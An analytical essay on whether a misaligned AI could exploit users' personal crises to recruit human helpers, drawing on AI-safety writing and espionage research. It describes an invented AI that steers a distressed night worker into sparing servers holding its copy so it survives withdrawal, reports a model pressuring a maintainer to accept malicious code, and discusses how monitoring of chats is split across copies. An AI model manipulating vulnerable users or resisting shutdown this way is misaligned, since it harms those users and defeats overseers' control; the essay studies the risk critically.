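# Whether a misaligned AI could exploit users' personal crises to gain human helpers

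## The question, the terms and the argument in steps

AI safety researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system might write software and send messages as well as any office worker, but it would still need people for tasks that require a body, a legal identity or physical access to a place such as a server room. The question is whether it could recruit these helpers from among the users who confide in it, by noticing who is going through a divorce, a bankruptcy or a bereavement and giving them, at the right moment, the last bit of encouragement towards a harmful act that serves its own aims.

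The question assumes that an AI system can have goals of its own, which is still in dispute. Training could produce such goals. Developers shape today's systems largely by trial and error, rewarding the outputs that people approve of. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Why Would AI Aim To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that because those people are sometimes misinformed, they will sometimes reward a system for deceiving them. Carlsmith (2021) argued from incentives instead in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reasoning that a highly capable agent with a problematic objective would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans, since power helps with most objectives.

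An AI system can have a use for people even if its aim is modest and temporary. In late July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model used false online identities to press a maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that nobody had prompted the model to do this and that human vigilance stopped it. As far as anyone can tell, the model's aim was to pass the test. Personal distress played no part in the paper's account.

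### What an AI would need people for

The most obvious reason an AI would need human helpers is to act in the physical world. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions) gains a person's physical abilities by hiring them, such as driving, carrying, meeting someone face to face and even smelling whether food has gone off. Krook thinks an AI needs only a willing or unwitting person to commit physical crimes, whereas earlier writers had assumed such crimes would have to wait for better robots.

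The next thing human helpers could provide is a legal identity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky imagined hundreds of millions of AI copies that had turned against humanity and needed somewhere to run without being shut down. Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, and because the property would officially belong to a human, the authorities would find the danger hard to detect. He listed several ways the AIs could get such allies, including manipulation, threats and sincere promises of good treatment later. The post is a thought experiment, and Karnofsky explicitly set aside why AIs would want any of this.

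Money is a weaker reason for a misaligned AI to seek human helpers. Karnofsky expected capable AIs to earn plenty of money themselves, for instance by trading. Spending it is harder, because on the hiring platforms Krook describes, a user must first provide card details or a login.

Human helpers could also get a misaligned AI past the barriers around closed systems. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) worry that staff at AI companies could "knowingly or unknowingly" help get a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of the company. The same reasoning applies to networks kept off the internet and to guarded buildings.

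Public support differs from the other kinds of help because it takes many people. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a less flattering one, so many users protested that some of the company's researchers were surprised. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that the model was not trying to raise an army, and ask what a clever system that did try could achieve. The question is fair, but the episode does little to answer it, because users gave up nothing by demanding a favourite product back, and doing so is far from harming somebody.

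### The terms

A helper is a person who does something that advances the AI's aim, and is witting if they know whom the act serves and unwitting otherwise. This distinction matters legally because a person who unknowingly carries out part of a crime may count as what English lawyers call an innocent agent, and Krook expects the liability of people who run errands for AI agents to depend on what they knew.

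A personal crisis is acute distress that a person feels unable to cope with, caused by an event such as divorce, debt, bereavement or humiliation. The same debt can ruin one person's sleep and barely trouble another, so neither a person nor an AI can identify a crisis from the event alone. Long-standing loneliness or mental illness may make a crisis more likely, but neither is a crisis by itself.

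An approach is an attempt by the AI to move one person towards becoming a helper. It could last one conversation or many months, and it can fail. A final push is an influence without which a wavering person would not have acted. This is a stricter standard than the one English criminal law applies to encouragement. Krook explains that a few approving words to a man who has just announced that he will kill the speaker's wife can be enough to make the speaker an accessory, and the encouragement need not be substantial. If the man would have killed her anyway, the words were encouragement but not a final push. An outsider will seldom be able to tell whether they were a final push.

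Dassanayake and colleagues define "misaligned" slightly more broadly, as describing a system that autonomously pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers *or* its users. Their definition would include a chatbot that did what its developers intended for a company bent on exploiting its customers. That case falls outside the question here because people would be responsible for the wrongdoing.

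### Six premises and one invented user

The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. The AI has an aim that people could advance.
2. It can tell which of its users are in crisis.
3. A crisis makes some people movable, that is, open to influence they would normally shrug off.
4. A well-timed push can move them to a harmful act.
5. Some of those moved can do something useful for the AI.
6. This goes unnoticed long enough to matter.

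Marek, an invented user, works nights at a company that rents out servers. The AI he talks to has acquired the aim of staying in operation after its developer withdraws it, and nobody knows this. A copy of its files is on a machine in Marek's building, and the AI cannot protect that copy itself, but Marek could (premise 1). His wife has left him and he is two months behind with the rent. He tells the AI about this most nights, in more detail than he has told his brother, and he has also mentioned where he works (premise 2). He sleeps badly, believes his manager despises him, and has begun to write that he no longer cares what happens to the job (premise 3).

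Then the manager orders him to erase a row of old machines. Marek is furious and types that he is tempted to leave them running. On an ordinary night he would have grumbled and done the work, and an ordinary assistant would have told him to do it. This assistant encourages him to leave them running, and he goes home without erasing them (4). The machine that holds the copy is in that row (5). His employer checks its inventory only once a year and nobody reads his conversations, so the copy runs for months (6).

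Marek is an unwitting helper. He thinks he has got back at his manager and doesn't know whose files he spared. If the AI had told him and he had spared them anyway, he would be a witting helper. The weeks of conversation are part of the approach only to the extent that the AI was steering them. The encouragement on the last night counts as a final push only because he would otherwise have erased the machines.

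The story runs smoothly because it was written that way. Marek's brother might have phoned that evening, a colleague might have noticed the lights on the rack, or Marek might have felt ashamed by the time he reached the car park. Since all the premises have to hold, modest doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. If each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 12 per cent (0.7 to the sixth power). Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has the same six-premise form, which is useful because a critic has to say which step fails.

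A large audience also helps the argument, up to a point. Premises 3 and 5 are limited to "some", so an AI that talks with a hundred million people could fail with all but a hundred of them and still have a hundred helpers. But after a failed approach, the person might show the conversation to a friend, a journalist or the police. A larger audience makes it more likely both that somebody will act and that somebody will talk, so a defender of the argument who counts it as an advantage under premise 4 must also account for it under premise 6.

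### Three cases that look similar

A chatbot can do serious harm to a distressed person without using them for any aim of its own. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told a companion he had created on the app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied with admiration and reassurance. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. The case bears only weakly on premise 4, because Chail already had the plan and being "part of the reason" is less than giving the final push. It has no bearing on premise 1, because the Queen's death would not have advanced any aim of the software's.

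Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* site. Chatbots have fed users' psychoses even though their makers never intended it and the same chatbots call such behaviour harmful when asked about it in the abstract. This is a failure of alignment in the everyday sense, but it is a separate question whether the behaviour serves an aim that a user could advance.

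The hardest case to classify comes from Lopez (2025), *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post based on hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. Lopez found users, most of whom had started with ChatGPT's 4o model, who had begun to act on behalf of an AI "persona". They posted its manifestos, founded forums for it, campaigned for AI rights and circulated prompts that bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. She thought the strongest predictors included mental illness, heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, and an interest in mysticism. These users look much like helpers, but a parasite in the biological sense that Lopez borrows for her title need not intend anything, and the interest they spread need not belong to anyone. Her evidence is also informal. She read what people chose to publish and had no comparison group, so the post cannot show how common the pattern is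 or whether distress came before it.

In the second kind of case, a human criminal or spy supplies the aim and AI does the searching. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national security, describes how AI agents could help intelligence services choose possible sources by their access, motivation and vulnerability. This covers much of premises 2 to 5, but with a government in place of the misaligned AI. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) makes the same distinction between a malicious human operator, who provides the intent and uses software for scale, and an agent whose goals have departed from its owner's. The target might not notice the difference, but it is decisive for the argument, because successes by human spies with AI tools would be evidence that such influence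 works but not that an AI would try it unasked.

An AI can also pay people to help it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. People list their skills and location there, and AI agents assign them tasks and pay them in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track an ordinary currency. Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 job offers visible on the site on one day that month. At least 99 had come through automated channels, the median pay was $25 per worker, and some sought help with fraud or impersonation. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used an automated channel, so workers could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them. There was only suggestive evidence that any offer came from an AI acting against its owner's wishes.

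These workers want the money and need not be unhappy. The site therefore raises an objection to the scenario, since an AI that can hire someone for $25 has little reason to spend weeks on a man in distress. The best reply is that a hired stranger has no legitimate reason to be in Marek's server room. Krook brings the two routes closer together, suggesting that an AI agent may *convince* someone to commit a crime they otherwise would not, and that its ability to pay is an added advantage over a chatbot. This is the closest any of these papers comes to describing a final push, but Krook does not connect it with personal crises.

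### Where the argument comes from

No one appears to have published the six premises as a single argument, so it has to be assembled from two literatures. Writing on AI safety supplies the beginning of the argument, in which a system has unwelcome aims and needs human allies, and has recently become more specific about which humans. Dassanayake and colleagues consider only employees of the company that builds the AI. Levy and colleagues also concentrate on leading AI laboratories, and explicitly leave persuasion of the general public to social scientists. They put five scenarios to eight researchers, who as a group found most of them realistic but disagreed about the risk, with almost every scenario ranked first by one researcher and last by another. With so few respondents, the survey shows little more than that specialists disagree. Ordinary users in trouble are mostly mentioned only in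 passing, as in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which includes the heading "Targeting vulnerable users" among the warning signs it counts as already observed.

The other literature is older and concerns people who betray an employer or a country. Its most systematic treatment of distress is Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers's critical-path model, in which personal stress is one of the factors that build up to such acts. AI appears in this literature chiefly as a tool for human recruiters, as in the SCSP paper, or as the possible traitor. A Lawfare writer takes the second view, comparing an AI model to an insider who may misuse the tasks and access that an organisation has entrusted to them. None of these writers considers an AI that recruits distressed members of the public for its own ends.

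## What a personal crisis contributes to a decision to betray

The argument's third premise is that a crisis makes some people open to influence they would normally resist. The best evidence on this concerns insiders (people whose authorised access to an organisation would let them harm it), particularly those who became spies. Governments have spent decades interviewing captured spies and examining their debts, marriages and personnel files, hoping to catch future spies sooner.

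### The critical path

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Shaw and Sellers reviewed past cases of spying, leaking, sabotage and workplace shootings. They found four elements that recurred in roughly the same order.

People bring predispositions with them when they join an organisation, including illnesses that affect judgement, such as depression or alcoholism, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to criminals, hackers or foreign services. In one study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Shaw and Sellers assert that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. This is hard to disprove because their list of predispositions includes anxiety and extreme shyness, which most organisations would find among their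 staff.

In the model, stressors such as a personal crisis then put pressure on these weak points. A stressor is any change that takes effort to adjust to, so a promotion can be one as well as a bankruptcy. The statistical evidence on stressors among spies consists mainly of two figures from a 2010 study. In that study, 78 per cent of insiders had gone through at least one bad event at work, such as a poor performance review or trouble with colleagues, before they communicated with a foreign government, and 92 per cent had done so before they handed over controlled information.

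These figures show very little. Shaw and Sellers took them from an unpublished manuscript by Rhiannon Weaver of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, so outsiders cannot easily check how she chose the cases or what she counted. They give no figure for colleagues who never spied, and many employees must have a bad review or a stressful office over several years. The rise from 78 to 92 per cent may only reflect the extra time for something to go wrong at work, since people normally make contact before they hand anything over. The claim that the four elements arrive in order rests on the same manuscript, and later in the article Shaw and Sellers list the order among the hypotheses that researchers could still test.

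By this stage the person's behaviour has usually begun to worry others, through lateness, arguments, security violations or unreported foreign trips. Shaw and Sellers say that 80 per cent of the offenders in a study of attacks on computer systems had come to their employer's attention for behaviour of this kind before they acted.

The employer's response can make matters worse. Managers may miss the signs, hold back because of privacy rules, or dismiss the person so harshly that they provoke the hostility they feared. One company fired its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, blaming its security staff's rude and humiliating treatment of him. The US Army took Chelsea Manning's weapon away after a violent episode but did not revoke her access to classified files, and she passed a huge number of them to WikiLeaks.

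Shaw and Sellers add that very few employees show all four elements, and that even those who do can leave the path to betrayal if something in their lives steadies them or the organisation intervenes well. An AI looking for helpers therefore could not treat every unhappy user as a candidate, and the same crisis could end differently depending on who responded to it. The evidence that such interventions work is thin, because organisations struggle to count the betrayals they prevented. In a later update for security practitioners, Shaw reports many cases in which therapy failed to prevent an insider act, and he warns managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a risk.

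### How a crisis narrows a person's view

In *The Psychology of Espionage*, the psychologist Ursula Wilder (2017) gives crisis a larger part, as one of three conditions for entering espionage, along with a dysfunctional personality and ease of opportunity. She is writing about people who spied mainly out of self-interest, not the few who felt a moral duty to do it. The personalities she has in mind are psychopathic, narcissistic, immature or some mixture of these. Opportunity means access to secrets and a customer for them, preferably one who seems generous and safe. She doesn't list a bad employer as a condition, but she warns that failures in the organisation can matter as much as the spy's character.

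In Wilder's account, a crisis first makes people feel threatened and feel that they have lost control. They then become helpless, and want either to fight the situation or to escape it at any cost. Their attention fixes on the present emergency, which Wilder calls "tunnel vision", and they get worse at planning and at foreseeing lasting consequences. A crime whose penalty may be years away then looks like a sensible solution, or like the only way out. Good judgement, self-control and a healthy conscience give some protection against this, and Wilder stresses that most people who go through a crisis never commit a crime in response.

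She illustrates the mechanism with cases and cites no experiments on it. It is plausible, but it explains only part of the decision. Tunnel vision would explain why people in crisis discount the risk of prison, but not why they consider espionage at all rather than drinking, resigning or calling a relative. Something has to suggest the crime, and an outsider would have the most influence at that point.

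Her three conditions also reinforce one another. People with difficult personalities tend to lose more jobs, fall out with more partners and have more money trouble, and each crisis makes their behavior worse. This makes it hard to isolate what the crisis contributes. If arrogance both ends a man's marriage and leads him to sell secrets, investigators will find a divorce shortly before the betrayal even if the divorce had no effect on his decision.

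*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) summarises a related account by the psychiatrist David Charney. Charney interviewed three spies who had wanted money, Earl Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan, and concluded that the underlying motive is most often a fear of failure, particularly in men. He attributes spying to an intolerable sense of failure, whatever the person's wealth or rank. He divides a spy's development into ten stages, with the betrayal following a long build-up. Three interviews are weak evidence for a ten-stage model, though at least one other spy has described himself in similar terms. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold the KGB the names of Russians secretly working for the United States, first did so for $50,000 to pay off his debts. He later said the money mattered because it showed he was not a failure.

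Herbig also draws on T. J. Thompson, who interviewed convicted spies and distinguished the crisis from the trigger. In Thompson's account, the crisis builds for some time while the person struggles with the idea of spying, until an event that may be quite small leads them to act. For example, someone going through a divorce may be barely coping until one more lawyer's bill arrives. The bill has the same effect as a deliberate final push, though nobody intended it that way. Someone who wanted to supply the trigger on purpose would have to know how close the person already was to acting.

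### Carney, Nicholson and Dolce

In 1983, Jeffrey Carney was a nineteen-year-old US Air Force linguist in West Berlin. He had grown up with severe abuse and had left school early to help support his mother, even paying for her divorce. On leave that year, he was shocked to find his father living in the house again. He was coming to terms with being gay, which put his military career at risk. He had also lost his certification as a language instructor, which he blamed on his supervisors' ill will.

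One night in April, Carney asked his friends and acquaintances to go out, and they all said no. He drank alone in several bars and thought about suicide. In one bar he happened to read an article about a Taiwanese pilot who had defected to mainland China and received money and a parade. Carney decided to show them all, took a taxi to Checkpoint Charlie, the crossing into East Berlin, and presented himself as a defector.

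Carney was humiliated and in despair that night, and he took a way out without thinking ahead, which closely fits Wilder's account. But he meant to leave the Air Force, not to spy on it. The East German officers who received him quickly persuaded him to go back to his base and work for them there. In his memoir, he recalls one of them telling him that he could do little in East Germany but a great deal inside the American military. He denies that they brainwashed him, but he admits that he lacked the conviction he claimed that morning and soon needed little prodding.

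A newspaper article not aimed at Carney gave him the idea for the crime, and skilled persuaders then turned his impulsive gesture into something useful to them. Of the well-described spy cases, this one comes closest to the third premise. The outcome also depended heavily on chance. If one friend had said yes, Carney might have gone home that night without committing the crime.

Shaw's update raises the possibility that suicidal thoughts like Carney's are a gateway to insider risk for some of the many people who have them but do not die by suicide. He calls this a useful hypothesis and has begun to collect cases. He cannot settle it with cases of insiders alone, because he would also need to know how many people had the same thoughts and harmed nobody.

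Jim Nicholson's crisis, by contrast, was invisible from outside. He was a senior CIA officer, second-in-command of a post in Asia, with a solid middle-class income and a career that seemed to be going well. But according to Wilder, he felt deeply humiliated at having no savings and frustrated that he could not give his children a more affluent life. In June 1994 he offered his services to the Russians. Ames's arrest four months earlier did not deter him. He noticed how long and how well the Russians had paid Ames, and he believed that his own technique was better.

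Nicholson's case counts as a crisis only if the word is defined very broadly, since many parents wish they could give their children more. If private dissatisfaction is enough, an investigator who already knows that a man spied will nearly always find a crisis in his past, and Wilder's claim that a crisis must trigger espionage could never be disproved. Nicholson also had reasons to present his motives favorably. He wrote from prison to a senior intelligence official that greed had never motivated him, and that he had acted because his children and his future were under threat. He later induced his youngest son, then 22, to collect more than $47,000 for him from Russian officials, which is hard to reconcile with the letter.

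Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, spied for South Africa during a period of family loss. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later his wife was diagnosed with cancer. She lived for about three more years. Dolce told an interviewer that he had been "a real mess" for about three years and that he did most of his spying during his wife's illness. Shaw and Sellers cite his case as an example of family tragedy acting as a stressor.

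Tunnel vision explains Dolce's case less well than Carney's, because one desperate night can explain Carney's taxi ride but hardly Dolce's three years of passing documents. Dolce also linked only the bulk of his spying to the illness. Herbig dates the start of the spying to 1979 and his arrest to 1988, a much longer period than the illness. His grief may have led him to spy more without being the reason he began.

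### Volunteers and recruits

Herbig classes Carney, Nicholson and Dolce as volunteers, meaning that they offered their services to a foreign power or other outsider without having been approached. Her study for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre draws on public sources and covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. She could establish how 207 of them started.

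| Began spying | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by a friend or relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 11 |
| All | 120 | 57 | 30 |

Volunteers make up 58 per cent of known spies, and foreign intelligence services recruited only slightly more than a quarter. The popular picture of a spymaster who picks out someone in crisis and persuades them to spy therefore fits only a minority of known cases.

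Herbig's figures do not show whether an AI's encouragement would lead more people in crisis to betray, because they count only people who went ahead. Encouragement would matter to those who wavered and stopped, and the figures leave them out. The fact that people in trouble walk into embassies of their own accord may mean that some are very close to acting and that a little encouragement could be enough. But people who would walk in anyway do not need encouragement, so an AI that supplied it would not have changed their decision.

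A spy classed as a volunteer may also have had a lot of earlier contact with the other side. Ames is called a volunteer because he approached the Soviets himself in 1985. Before that, with the CIA's approval, he had lunch every couple of weeks for about three years with the chief New York correspondent of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, and later said he had indirectly learned a lot about the Soviets from him. Nobody seems to have asked Ames to spy at those lunches, but they made the Soviets familiar to him.

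An AI in daily use would have a similar advantage, and it would change Wilder's third condition in particular. Volunteers have had to find their own customer, most often by contacting an embassy, even though newspapers have widely reported that the FBI watches the likely embassies. This takes some resolve and leaves time for second thoughts. A user who confides in a misaligned AI is already talking to the customer and may not know it.

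Herbig's figures on life events are of limited help. For the six months before the spying began, the public record shows trouble with debt in 68 of the 209 cases, marital problems in 20, separation or divorce in 19, a new engagement or marriage in 11, and the death of a relative or close friend in seven. She could name an immediate trigger, such as a financial emergency or a conflict at work, in at most 39 cases, fewer than one in five.

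These counts are minimums, because Herbig says that much of the information is missing, and newspapers are unlikely to have recorded a private humiliation like Nicholson's. They therefore don't disprove the claim that a crisis always comes first. The count for debt is the most reliable, and money was also the most common motive in her study, although debt is often chronic rather than a sudden crisis.

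### What recruiters do with a crisis

A professional recruiter may cause part of a target's distress. Wilder says that intelligence officers look for signs of trouble in a person's life, and that some services also make the trouble worse, for instance by adding to the person's debts. She calls this "ripening". She gives no count, so it is unclear whether the practice is routine or limited to a few services.

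Her fullest example is Sharon Scranage, a CIA secretary posted to Africa in 1983, three years after she had divorced an abusive husband. A man she met two days after arriving drew her into an affair, then used affection and fear to make her dependent on him and to cut her off from colleagues who might have helped. She gave him the identities of CIA staff and agents, and later called herself a puppet in his hands. Her divorce was long past by then, and he had largely created the state in which she betrayed her employer.

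Scranage's story suggests a stronger version of the third premise, in which the influence comes first and the crisis follows. An AI that did not have to wait for misfortune would have more possible helpers, but this approach would take longer and give friends more time to notice a change. Recruiters also have a reason to ease the crisis afterwards. Wilder says that good handlers steady and reassure their spies, because a person who is falling apart cannot go on supplying secrets for long.

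Shaw and Sellers suggest that both investigators and recruiters could use their model. Investigators could add up a person's predispositions, stressors and other risks into a score. An intelligence officer could use the same score to judge whether a foreign official is open to recruitment or too risky to recruit, and update it as the official's life changes. Recruiters could therefore find troubled employees with a method meant to protect them. Its value to recruiters is uncertain, though, because Shaw and Sellers concede that nobody has firmly established that such methods can predict who will act.

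A crisis can also lead people to report a recruiter instead of helping him. The US Navy communications specialist John Walker spied for the Soviet Union for well over a decade and recruited his brother, his son and a friend. He repeatedly offered his daughter money to join, and she refused each time. His ex-wife called the FBI after he stopped her support payments. His daughter called separately while fighting to regain custody of her child, after her husband had threatened to expose Walker if she pursued it.

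### Who is missing from the evidence

The studies of spies cover only those who were discovered. Wilder's three conditions rest on case studies of arrested spies and on a government project that interviewed more than 40 of them in prison. Herbig also includes some who defected, died before trial or received immunity. Missing the undiscovered spies probably exaggerates the importance of crisis, because someone who drunkenly crosses a border on impulse is easier to catch than someone who spies calmly and spends the money carefully.

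Hindsight adds to the problem, as Wilder acknowledges, because warning signs look obvious once the outcome is known. Her article gives two accounts of how Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, got started. In one, a posting to New York strained the family's finances so badly that his wife broke into the children's piggy banks. In the other, he read the files of Russian agents at work, thought their methods amateurish and wondered whether he could do better. Both accounts may be true, but only the first describes a personal crisis.

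Spies' own accounts of why they betrayed are not always reliable. William Kampiles, who sold the Soviets a satellite manual after leaving the CIA, told an interviewer that bitterness about his job may have been part of his motive but that, looking back, it was not really clear. Others know their motives but have reason to make them sound better. Herbig notes that for some offenders the only evidence about motive is the justification they gave afterwards.

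The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. To learn how much a crisis adds, researchers would have to compare people with similar access and personalities who had and had not been through one. Since only a tiny fraction of cleared staff ever spy, such a study would need an enormous number of people, and Wilder says that there are too few arrests for a useful statistical analysis. Shaw has since revised the critical-path model with help from more than 2,000 practitioners who trained in it, adding stresses that the original left out, such as mergers and the Covid pandemic. The practitioners' experience is useful, but because they already use the model, they are not well placed to discover whether it is wrong.

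Another difference is that Carney, Nicholson and Dolce all knew they were betraying their country. The most likely kind of helper is unwitting, like Marek, the invented night worker, and has much less to overcome. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, was partly unwitting. He believed the secrets he sold to a friend were going to Taiwan, when they were going to China. But he still knew he could go to jail, and he was in no evident crisis. He liked to gamble and hoped for a well-paid job after he retired.

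What Marek does is more like sabotage by aggrieved staff than espionage. Shaw and Sellers say that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 per cent of the sabotage of critical infrastructure information systems in one study, but the endnote for that figure leads to an essay on why people spy, so its origin is unclear. Even if the figure is right, it describes people who had a grievance and had already lost their jobs. It doesn't show whether somebody else's encouragement would have influenced them, or would influence a man who still had a job to lose.

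## What an AI can see of its users and how well it recognises a crisis

The second premise, that an AI can tell which of its users are in crisis, looks like the easiest of the six to grant. An intelligence officer who wants to know whether someone is in trouble has to watch from outside or ask people who know them, whereas chatbot users describe their troubles unprompted. But a company runs many copies of a model at once, and each copy works only from the text that the company's software gives it. The premise tends to suggest, wrongly, a single AI that knows millions of people intimately.

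### Access to one conversation, one user or all of them

Some copies see only a single conversation. If Marek's assistant had worked like this, it would have started each evening knowing nothing about him. On the last night it would have seen that he was furious with his manager, but it would have learned about his wife and the unpaid rent only if he mentioned them again or it asked.

A copy with memory of a user's past conversations can have far more information, sometimes more than the user's family has. Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old health policy analyst who is the subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), told her parents that she was sleeping badly and feeling anxious, which they put down to her job search. For months she told ChatGPT, in the role of a therapist called Harry, what she kept from her parents, her best friend and her human therapist,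 who did not know that she was suicidal. She died in February 2025, and her friend later found the exchange, which was nearly 1,800 pages long.

For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and asked eight of them to keep a diary for four weeks. Most had started with work, school assignments or planning, and had moved on to relationships and distress so gradually that many did not notice. Some said they told the chatbot things they would not tell friends, for fear of being a burden. The study recruited only people who already used chatbots this way, so it cannot show how common this shift is, but it does show how someone who adopted an assistant to draft emails could end up giving it a detailed account of a divorce.

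Even a complete record holds only what the user typed, and companies decide how much of it reaches the copy of the AI that is talking to the user. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from a user's earlier chats into later ones. They are written by a model trained for safety reasoning, concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and are kept only for a limited time. A copy could learn from such a note that a user had talked about suicide the week before, but the note would probably not mention a problem like Marek's rent.

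An agent that could search many users' records would come closest to the popular picture. The nearest thing OpenAI has described is its monitoring for violence and other misuse. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and reasoning models examine what users write and do, and flag some accounts for trained staff to assess. This monitoring covers a huge number of people, but as OpenAI describes it, the software flags accounts and doesn't hold conversations.

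A single process therefore seldom has both detailed knowledge of one user and a view of many. The copy Marek confides in cannot look up anyone else, while the monitor that scans everyone has little information about Marek until something he types triggers it, and then people do the closer reading. The monitor and the chats are connected in places. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that adults can nominate a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert if the user seems at risk of self-harm. When the monitoring picks up a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person, so the result of a scan can already change what appears in one user's chat. A misaligned agent that controlled both the monitor and the chats would have both kinds of information, but it would need access to stored conversations and a way to steer live ones, and an ordinary chatbot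 has neither.

Copies of one model share the same weights, so a disposition that training left in one is present in all of them. If that disposition were to encourage distressed users towards acts that serve the model, copies in a hundred thousand separate conversations would each act on it without communicating. The AI would not need access to every user's records, because each copy could apply the same rule to the user in its own conversation.

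With only a shared disposition, copies of an AI can follow the same rule but cannot pass each other new information. The copy that talks to Marek would have to learn from somewhere that its files are in his building. If the files arrived there after training, its weights cannot contain that fact, and Marek cannot tell the copy because he doesn't know it either. Nor could the copies compare candidates, or find out that another copy had already tried Marek's colleague and failed. For Marek's story to work, the AI would need either a source of outside information or a cruder rule, such as encouraging everybody to leave old machines running, which would help it only by luck.

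### How many users are in crisis

The best figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble. Converting these shares into numbers of people requires a count of weekly users. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a figure of over 800 million for September 2025, and NPR used 900 million in August 2026.

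| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

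Adding up the rows would count some people twice, because one person can show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI calls the shares initial estimates that may change materially, and says that software which catches a useful part of such rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. The right-hand column assumes the shares held steady for almost a year. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer figures, and NPR was still using the 0.15 per cent for suicidal planning.

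Other companies have disclosed less. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites Google's claim that its chatbot Gemini has more than 750 million active users, and outside estimates of 18 to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude. It attributes much of the gap in public knowledge about these users' mental health to deliberate opacity by the companies. Applying OpenAI's percentages to Gemini would be guesswork, because its users may differ from ChatGPT's and Google's count may not be weekly.

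OpenAI's figures count psychiatric emergencies and a form of attachment to the chatbot, which are different from the personal crises at issue here. A user can be deeply attached to a chatbot while the rest of life goes well. Marek, despite his troubles, would probably fall into none of the three rows. He shows no sign of psychosis and has not mentioned suicide. Divorce, debt and bereavement are common, so the number of users in an ordinary crisis is probably many times larger than any figure in the table. It is unknown how many of them type enough about it for a model to notice. One survey cited by NPR found that three in ten American adults use digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

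The argument therefore does not fail for lack of distressed users. A weekly figure understates their number, because different people are in crisis in different weeks.

### How well models recognise distress

Nearly all the published tests grade a model's replies, which show only indirectly what the model recognised. A model may recognise that a user is desperate and still answer badly. Another may score well by printing a helpline number whenever the word "suicide" appears, yet miss all subtler signs. The argument that an AI could exploit a crisis depends only on recognition, because an AI that meant to do so would have no interest in giving the reply that clinicians want.

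Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran one of the largest of these tests. They collected 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 2,160 fictional scenarios based on these cases, varying the person's age, sex and income. For each scenario it also wrote a series of messages that follow the stages clinicians use to describe how a condition develops. In one scenario, a little girl first chats about her puppy, later calls the chatbot her secret best friend, and eventually cannot stop crying when it fails to answer. The researchers fed the messages to four models and obtained 157,054 exchanges. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply, except those to the opening small talk, made harm more or less likely.

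About 53 per cent of the graded replies made things better, 37 per cent made them worse and the rest made no difference. The models did worse early in a crisis than later. GPT-5, the best of the four, gave helpful replies 76 per cent of the time when the signs were faint and 93 per cent of the time at the fourth stage. The researchers conclude that models struggle to pick up subtle signs. Excluding neutral replies, 77 per cent were helpful for depression but only 45 per cent for homicide. Of the six kinds of crisis, homicide is the closest to the case of a user who might harm somebody else.

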